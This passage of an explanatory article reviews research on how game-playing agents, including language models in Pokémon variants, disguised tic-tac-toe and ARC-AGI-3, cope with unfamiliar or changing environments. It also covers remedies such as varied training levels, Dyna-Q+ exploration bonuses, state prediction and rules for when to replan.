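| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Text the model wrote, in tokens (word fragments) | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Mentions of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated screens | 8% | 11% |

The model wrote "blocked" 3.4 times as often in the unfamiliar game and noted repeated dialogue 5.7 times as often, though some of the repeated conversations were deliberate. The first figure counts uses of the word, not collisions with walls, because qingze had no access to the game's memory and searched the model's text instead. The model also wrote 80% more in that run. For the same amount of text, "blocked" appeared about 1.9 times as often.

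The comparison uses one run per game, and qingze points out that the games differ in more than familiarity. The fan-made game starts in a warehouse maze that is much harder to get through than FireRed's opening town, so the slower progress can't all be attributed to missing guides.

The logs help explain what went wrong. On turn 456, the model stood in front of a building that it described as looking like a Pokémon Center, and walked on. More than 1,000 turns later, a quest sent it to the Pokémon Center on that island, but it went back to its starting base instead. By the end of the run, it was still guessing where the building was. It had begun a map in its notes, sketching some rooms and how they connected in a notation it had made up, but the map was too incomplete to plan with. In FireRed, its knowledge of the guides would have made up for this weakness.

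*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) reports a similar contrast with a different system. Its agent cleared several milestones in Pokémon Red but never left the starting town in Pokémon Brown, another game based on the same series. On the first screen of Pokémon Red, the agent set a goal of triggering a scene with Professor Oak by trying to leave town, although nothing on the screen could have suggested this. These games also have different maps, so the result has some of the same weakness as qingze's comparison.

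Chess allows a tighter comparison, because the rules can stay the same while the positions become less familiar. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that language models play decently in positions similar to those probably in their training data, but that their generalisation beyond them is brittle. The study argues that a player who has learned the rules should follow them just as well in strange positions, as people seem to. Legal moves in familiar positions are therefore weak evidence that a model knows the rules, just as good directions without detours were weak evidence that the taxi networks had learned a street map.

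### A familiar game in disguise

Changing how a game looks while keeping its structure has the opposite advantage, because the game can't become harder in principle. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) did this with tic-tac-toe. In one disguise, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a three-by-three square whose rows, columns and diagonals each add up to 15, so every line in tic-tac-toe corresponds to a winning set of numbers. A harder disguise adds 5 to every number, which makes the winning total 30. Another turns the numbers into jumps across a river.

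Six language models played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. The strongest models already played tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, so the researchers left them out of this test. The table shows the share of optimal moves, excluding positions where every move was equally good.

| Model | Ordinary tic-tac-toe | Numbers adding up to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% |
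| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Rada and Lisý conclude that disguises leave performance largely unchanged, which fairly describes the group but not every model. GPT-OSS made more than twice as many mistakes with the numbers as in the ordinary game, while three other models played better. Qwen and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well with the numbers but got worse in the river story. The models also wrote more per move as the disguises became harder, so extra reasoning may have offset the unfamiliar form.

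Models sometimes recognised the game despite the disguise. In summaries of their reasoning, GPT-5 nano, GPT-OSS and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe more than 90% of the time when the total was 15. A model that recognises the game can translate the position and use a strategy it remembers. With a total of 30, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game in only about a quarter of the summaries and still played almost perfectly. This is better evidence of reasoning from the rules, though the model may have recognised the game without naming it.

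These results are consistent with the Pokémon runs. The disguised games have the same positions and moves as tic-tac-toe, so the model's old knowledge is still correct once the model translates it. In Team Rocket Edition, the model's knowledge of the official story helped little, and it had to learn a large map that it could see only one screen at a time. Tic-tac-toe needs no such map because the player can see the whole position.

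The same study suggests that memorised strategies are of limited use to a model in a larger game. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 played ordinary Connect Four, which has well-known published strategies, against a tree-search program that sometimes makes mistakes. Each model lost all ten of its games, after making about ten moves on average. All three had beaten a random opponent every time, so they knew how to play.

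### Games with nothing to remember

When every map is new, a model can't rely on a guide, so its failures must have another cause. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested language models in randomly generated grids, where they had to collect three key fragments and leave through a door. A model saw only the five-by-five area around it, sometimes with errors. Conditions shifted every 25 steps, and the game moved the player to another cell every 50 steps. After 100 steps, the player's actions changed in cost or reliability.

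Four of the five models finished between 22% and 50% of games, depending on the model and the size of the grid. The fifth, a Qwen3 model running without extended reasoning, almost never finished. Some agents committed too early to a guess about the hidden rules or failed to adjust after a shift. This is a weakness in the general procedure for learning a game and doesn't involve a memorised route. But all the disturbances were active at once, so we can't tell from the main results how much each contributed.

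Scores on unfamiliar games have since risen quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of games that are new to the player, all of which people can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the best score the foundation reported for a leading model was 0.50%. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in early September. Older failures on new games are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

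That score comes from the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, manages its record of the game and carries out its actions. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The 37-point gap comes from the harness. Part of a language-model agent's map may be in its notes or stored history, as it was in Team Rocket Edition, so anyone comparing an original game with an altered one needs to use the same harness for both.

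ARC-AGI-3's games have no familiar original, so they don't test what happens when old knowledge misleads an agent. To test this, qingze next plans to have the model play the official FireRed with the same graphics and rules but a rearranged map, so that the published guides will lead it to the wrong places.

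## Keeping an agent able to adapt

The first way to keep an agent adaptable is to vary the games it trains on. Variety alone may not give it a map, so a developer may also want the agent to learn a model of the game and keep that model up to date. An agent with both a model and a fast procedure needs a rule for when to plan. Each of these measures takes extra training time, loses reward to exploration or requires more computation during play.

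### Widening the agent's experience

Policy confounding comes from training on near-identical games, so the most direct remedy is to make those games less alike. In the icy T-maze, a replay buffer of 100,000 experiences gave DQN enough variety, but one of 10,000 did not. A large buffer takes more memory, and because it discards its oldest experiences first, it may only delay the problem. Suau and colleagues suggest looking for better ways to choose which experiences to keep.

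Continued exploration also helped. In the original runs, DQN's share of random actions fell from 100% to zero over the first 20,000 steps. When the researchers held it at 10% for the rest of training, DQN coped with the ice even with the small buffer. On the 25-cell grid, this much randomness would take an agent off its usual route in about one game in six. PPO has no setting that guarantees a fixed share of random actions, so the researchers changed the maze to replace 20% of PPO's actions with random ones. With this change, PPO's return on the ice no longer fell after it had settled on a route.

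Random actions also worked in Diversion but not in Key2Door, where the agent has to fetch a key before going to the door. This is probably because every training game started at the key's end of the corridor, so a few random steps would rarely bring the agent to the door without the key. A developer who controls the simulator could start some games near the door, though Suau and colleagues did not test this.

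Exploration reduces reward during training and can be dangerous outside a simulator. Too much noise also changes which policy is best. If one in five steps is random, an agent walking beside a cliff does better by staying well away from the edge, and it may keep taking that longer path after the noise stops.

Even a change that the agent meets in training may be too rare to affect its behaviour much. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) trained agents to reach an invisible target at the end of a corridor. A pink section of wall was open in a fixed proportion of training games, which created a shortcut. The agents could see the colour and distance of the walls in front of them. Training continued for six million steps after the agents started reaching the target. The researchers then tested them from the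 same 50 starting positions with the shortcut open and with it closed.

Agents trained with the shortcut open in 10% of games used it in about half of the tests where it was available. Those trained with it open in 30% or more used it nearly every time. All the agents quickly learned the route for a closed wall, so the extra variety did little harm. The number of open games may matter as much as their proportion, and Liu and Borisyuk think that all the agents might have become optimal with longer training. The agents' networks represented location consistently long before their navigation strategies had fully developed, so the missed shortcuts weren't simply due to a lack of a sense of position. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents would use an opening in a part of the wall that had always been closed.

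Developers can prepare an agent for new layouts by having a program generate its training levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Karl Cobbe, Oleg Klimov and colleagues measured how many levels an agent needs. They trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels of the platform game CoinRun, then tested them on new ones. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and some gap remained even at 16,000. Agents that played a new level in every training game did best.

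Cobbe and colleagues extended this work to 16 games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised scores on the training levels. The researchers also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, in which finishing one level led to the next. These agents progressed through the sequence and seemed to be learning the game, but they did badly when the levels came in random order.

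A few hundred levels may therefore be far too few, especially if each is large. *Graph augmented Deep Reinforcement Learning in the GameRLand3D environment* (Beeching, Peter and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent on 128 generated landscapes, each 250 metres square. On four new landscapes, it reached 69.6% of its goals, compared with 89.9% for agents trained on those landscapes alone. More levels don't help if none of them varies the feature that later changes. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents ran past a coin that had been moved, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level.

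### Keeping the map up to date

A developer can't anticipate every change, so an agent may also need a map that it can correct during play. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), Sutton described the Dyna family of agents, which alternate between acting in the real game and practising on a learned model of it. One of them, Dyna-Q, stores action values as Q-learning does and practises on its model after each real move.

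1. It updates the value of the action it has just taken.
2. It records the state and reward that followed, replacing any earlier entry for that state and action.
3. It picks a number of entries from its map at random and updates their values as if it had just made those moves again.

Dyna-Q still chooses each move by looking up values, so it can act quickly. The simulated moves take extra computation, but they spread the effects of a change to distant states without more real moves.

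Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, uses two mazes to show what happens when an agent's map is out of date. In the blocking maze, the agent, Dyna-Q, first learns a short route through a gap at one end of a barrier. After 1,000 steps, that gap closes and another opens at the far end, leaving only a longer route. Dyna-Q's map is now too optimistic, because it still includes the short route. The agent heads for the old gap, hits the wall and corrects that part of its map. It earns nothing for a while, but eventually finds the new gap.

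In the shortcut maze, the agent starts with one long route, and a shorter one opens later while the long one stays open. This time the map makes the maze look worse than it is, because it still has a wall where the new gap is. Dyna-Q never found the shortcut. Practising on the map made it even less likely to do so, because every simulated move reinforced its preference for the old route. DreamerV2 had the same difficulty when deadly lava became harmless in Balloch's maze.

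Dyna-Q+ deals with this by adding a bonus for actions that the agent hasn't tried recently. If the map predicts a reward of $r$ for an action, the simulated updates use

$$r+\kappa\sqrt{\tau}$$

instead, where $\tau$ is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that state in the real game, and $\kappa$ is a small constant. Dyna-Q+ also includes actions it has never tried in its simulated practice.

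For example, suppose the map shows a wall beside the start of the 25-cell grid, where the usual route is worth 0.478 with a discount factor of 0.9. According to the map, a move into the wall leaves the agent where it is and delays the reward by one step, so the move is worth 0.430. Ignoring the bonuses on other moves, the agent will test the wall once its bonus exceeds the difference of 0.048. With $\kappa=0.001$, this takes about 2,290 steps, or 286 games. If the wall is still there, $\tau$ returns to zero and the agent waits just as long before testing it again. With $\kappa=0.01$, it would wait only 23 steps and would spend much of its time bumping into walls.

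An agent that took 10% of its actions at random would test this wall sooner, about once in 40 games. The bonus is more useful for changes further away. If an opening is five moves off the usual route, and the agent's normal choice at each step would return it to that route, random exploration has to produce five particular actions in a row, which has about a one in 100 million chance per attempt. In Dyna-Q+, simulated updates pass the bonus back from state to state, so the agent can plan a whole trip to check an old entry.

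In the textbook's blocking-maze experiment, Dyna-Q+ did better than Dyna-Q even before the maze changed, which *Worksheet 9* asks students to explain. This was probably because its exploration bonus helped it find the short route sooner. But in the shortcut maze, its lead narrowed before the new gap opened, because it kept checking for changes while Dyna-Q collected rewards. The bonus also treats every entry in the model as equally likely to change, and it requires a separate count for every state-action pair, which is impractical in a game with very many states.

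For larger games, developers have to use less exact forms of exploration. Balloch compared eleven exploration methods for model-free agents in games that changed suddenly. The methods that helped most added randomness or explicitly encouraged varied behaviour. One of them, NoisyNets, which adds noise to the network's weights, did well both when a door began to need a different key and when a simulated walking robot's thighs became longer. A method's performance before the change appeared to predict its performance afterwards in the robot task, but not in the door task. A developer choosing a method by its score in the original game might therefore pick one that adapts badly.

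Correcting a map is also easier if each entry can change without affecting the others. In LoCA tests, neural world models that learned about a new reward in one place could make worse predictions elsewhere. Balloch's program WorldCloner avoids this by storing its map as a list of rules, such as one for what happens when the agent uses a key on a door. When an observation contradicts a rule, the program splits that rule and adds a new one for the exception. It then trains the policy in a simulation based on the corrected rules.

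Over three runs per change, WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO to a different key and to lava that became harmless or harmful. DreamerV2 adapted faster than WorldCloner to the different key, but it missed the path across the harmless lava, which WorldCloner found. Rules like WorldCloner's suit small grids, where a short list of facts describes each state. For a game that shows only pixels, a developer would first need a reliable way to turn the image into such a list.

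### Training a language model to predict the game

Training on reward can also narrow the behaviour of a language-model agent. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, presented as rows of symbols. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the models solved puzzles more often in a single attempt but less often at least once in eight attempts. They had become better at repeating a solution but less likely to find one by trying different approaches.

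As a remedy, the researchers taught the model how the game works before training it on reward. The model first played on its own, describing the current state and predicting the next one before each action. The researchers replaced these descriptions and predictions with the true states, then fine-tuned the model on the corrected records. They also added the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the input. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

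| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None on this game | 16.3% | 47.3% |
| Reward only | 25.6% | 34.0% |
| State prediction, then reward | 36.3% | 40.6% |
| Reward, with coordinates in the input | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| State prediction, then reward, with coordinates | 59.8% | 69.5% |

The combined method more than doubled the success rate of ordinary training, but the coordinates alone account for most of the gain in single attempts. State prediction made a larger difference to success in eight attempts, which suggests that it kept more approaches available. The accuracy of the states used in training also mattered. A model fine-tuned on its own guesses about the states instead of the true ones solved only 39.2% of puzzles in one attempt, even with coordinates.

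The method therefore needs a simulator that reveals the true state and an extra round of training. By the end of reward training, the model's predictions were still only right 46.6% of the time, up from 31.9%, so a plan several moves long would often depend on a wrong prediction. Chen and colleagues use state prediction to prepare the model for reward training, but the model doesn't plan with its predictions.

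Training on Sokoban showed little sign of making the model adaptable to other games. Afterwards, it solved 15.9% of puzzles in FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, compared with 17.2% before any training. It also solved only 0.9% of larger Sokoban puzzles with two boxes instead of one. These results come from single runs with small models, so they are weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do.

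### Deciding when to plan

An agent with both a fast procedure and a map needs a way to choose between them. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed how the brain might do this in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005). In their model, one system searches a map and another looks up cached values. Each estimates the reward an action will bring and how uncertain that estimate is, and the brain acts on the more certain estimate.

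Early in training, planning with the map gives more certain estimates than cached values do, because a few observations are enough to predict the results of many routes. Cached values need repeated experience before information about the reward reaches earlier states. Their uncertainty keeps falling with practice, while planning always has some uncertainty because its search is limited and its errors accumulate. The agent therefore eventually relies on cached values, which could explain why well-trained rats may keep working for food they no longer want. Planning stays more certain for longer near the reward, where it needs only a short search.

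Suppose the error in a cached value is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ games, while the error in planning is 0.1 at eight moves from the goal and 0.025 at two moves. The cached value then becomes more accurate than planning after 25 games at eight moves from the goal, but only after 400 games at two moves.

This rule saves no computation if the agent has to make a plan before it can tell how reliable the plan is. Mehdi Keramati and colleagues therefore suggested in 2011 that an animal plans only when the expected improvement in its choice is worth the delay. Uncertainty estimates based on past games are also unreliable after a sudden change. If a wall appears on the usual route, the cached values still look as reliable as before.

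An artificial agent can use less computation by following its memorised route until an observation contradicts it. To detect a contradiction, the agent stores the observation it expects after each action.

1. Take the stored action and compare the result with the prediction.
2. If they match, continue along the route.
3. If they don't, correct the map and search for a new route from the current state.
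4. After the new route has worked several times, store it as the fast path.

On the 25-cell grid with a wall at (4,1), this agent wastes one move and then takes the same detour as an agent that always searches. On an unchanged grid, the rule requires one comparison per move and no search.

In a game with random events, the agent shouldn't replan after every surprise. If moves fail at random 10% of the time, the chance of three random failures in a row at the same place is 0.1%. An agent that waits for the third failure before replanning would replan needlessly in less than 1% of eight-move games, but it would bump into a real wall two more times than an agent that replans after the first failure.

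Beeching and colleagues used a version of this rule in their three-dimensional landscapes, where agents can jump and use jump pads. Their program scatters points across a new landscape, then has the trained policy try to travel between neighbouring points. Each successful trip becomes a link in a graph, weighted by the number of steps it took. During play, a standard search finds the sequence of points with the fewest total steps, and the policy moves the agent from one point to the next. If the agent gets no closer to its next point for 50 time-steps, the program plans again from the agent's current position.

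With the graph, success on new landscapes rose from 69.6% to 85.9%, and from 55.6% to 80.9% for the most distant goals. Even on a one-kilometre-square landscape where the policy had trained, a graph raised success from 72% to 92%. Replanning improved every version of the method that the researchers examined. However, the program has to build the graph before the agent can use it. Larger graphs gave better results but took longer to build and search, and repeating the test trips to remove unreliable links added more time.

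Replanning alone doesn't correct the graph. If a bridge disappears, the search may keep choosing the same broken link, so the agent also has to record the failure. Beeching and colleagues leave the problem of changing landscapes to future work.

Comparing predictions with observations won't reveal a new shortcut, so the agent still needs occasional checks like those of Dyna-Q+. If the goal moves, an agent that compares only its own position with the prediction won't notice until it reaches the goal's old location, so the comparison should include the goal's position when the goal is visible.

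### When a map isn't worth its cost

A simple calculation can help a developer decide whether to keep a map at all. Let $q$ be the chance per game that a change defeats the memorised route, $L$ the reward that an agent with a map would then save, and $c$ the cost per game of maintaining the map. The map is worth keeping if

$$qL>c.$$

If the route fails once in 1,000 games and a map would save 200 games' reward each time, keeping the map is worthwhile as long as it reduces reward by no more than a fifth of one game's reward per game. If the developer can easily retrain the agent before anyone uses it again, $L$ is small and the map may not be worth keeping. Frequent changes don't necessarily make a map more valuable, because they also make it less accurate, which reduces $L$.

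The foraging study by Madani and colleagues shows how quickly the benefit can shrink. It tested agents that followed the smell of food and one that memorised a route by storing the last action it had taken in each cell the day before. The table compares three agents on a 15-by-15 grid with barriers in 30% of its cells. Each agent explored the cells it had visited least that day whenever its main strategy failed or ran out of time.

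| Main strategy | Average steps, no change or movement errors | Average steps, 10% of barriers move each day and 2% of moves go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised route | 39 | 209 |
| Smell of food | 70 | 99 |
| Map with planning | 18 | 80 |

In the stable world, the memorised route was better than following the smell but still took twice as long as planning, because it kept the detours the agent made on the day it first found the food. In the changing world, it was the worst of the three, probably because it was often blocked. If 10% of the barriers move, each open cell has roughly a 4% chance of being blocked the next day, so a 14-step route has roughly a 43% chance of being blocked somewhere.

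The map's advantage over smell also shrank, from needing just over a quarter as many steps to needing about four-fifths as many. The agent with the map averaged 80 steps, against 200 for a simpler agent that combined smell with mostly random moves. But on the median day the two took 35 and 37 steps, so the map helped mainly by preventing very bad days. The simpler agent's average also fell to 127 when each of its strategies ran for a fixed 20 steps at a time, instead of a limit that started at five and kept doubling. Some of the map's apparent benefit therefore came from the simpler agent switching strategies at poorly chosen times.

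Movement errors especially harm a map because the agent tracks its position by counting its own steps. With a 2% error rate, about a quarter of 14-move trips include a slip, and longer trips include one more often. After several days with such errors, an agent could remember five or six possible locations for food that had never moved. Following a smell doesn't require the agent to know its own position, and with enough movement errors, smell combined with random moves worked better than the map. This advantage could be greater on larger grids.

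A map is also of little use if the goal moves unpredictably. When food appeared at random in one of four corners, the planning agent averaged 159 steps with up to five days of memories, about the same as the agent that combined smell with random moves. Ten days of memories reduced the average to 129. When the food visited the four corners in a fixed order, five days of memories reduced it to 33, because the agent could learn the pattern.

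An agent that uses a map also needs more searches and more memories when the world changes and its movements sometimes fail. On the 15-by-15 grid, the median number of searches per day rose from one in the stable world to 5.5 with moving barriers and movement errors, and the number of stored memories rose from 309 to 517. On a 25-by-25 grid, the agent needed ten searches a day and about 1,700 memories. The step counts don't include this extra computation and storage, so the map's real advantage is smaller than the difference in steps. The agent couldn't avoid the extra work by keeping an old map, because its performance got worse when the researchers stopped updating its memories after ten days.

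Learning action values from reward was a poor substitute in so short a life. In an empty, unchanging grid, DQN averaged 80 steps over its first 20 days and needed about 200 days to bring its average down to 20. With barriers in 10% of cells, its learning became unstable, and on some days it took tens of thousands of steps. An agent with a reliable cue such as smell can use it together with a map. In the changing world, an agent that combined planning, smell and exploration of the least-visited cells averaged 56 steps, compared with 80 without smell.
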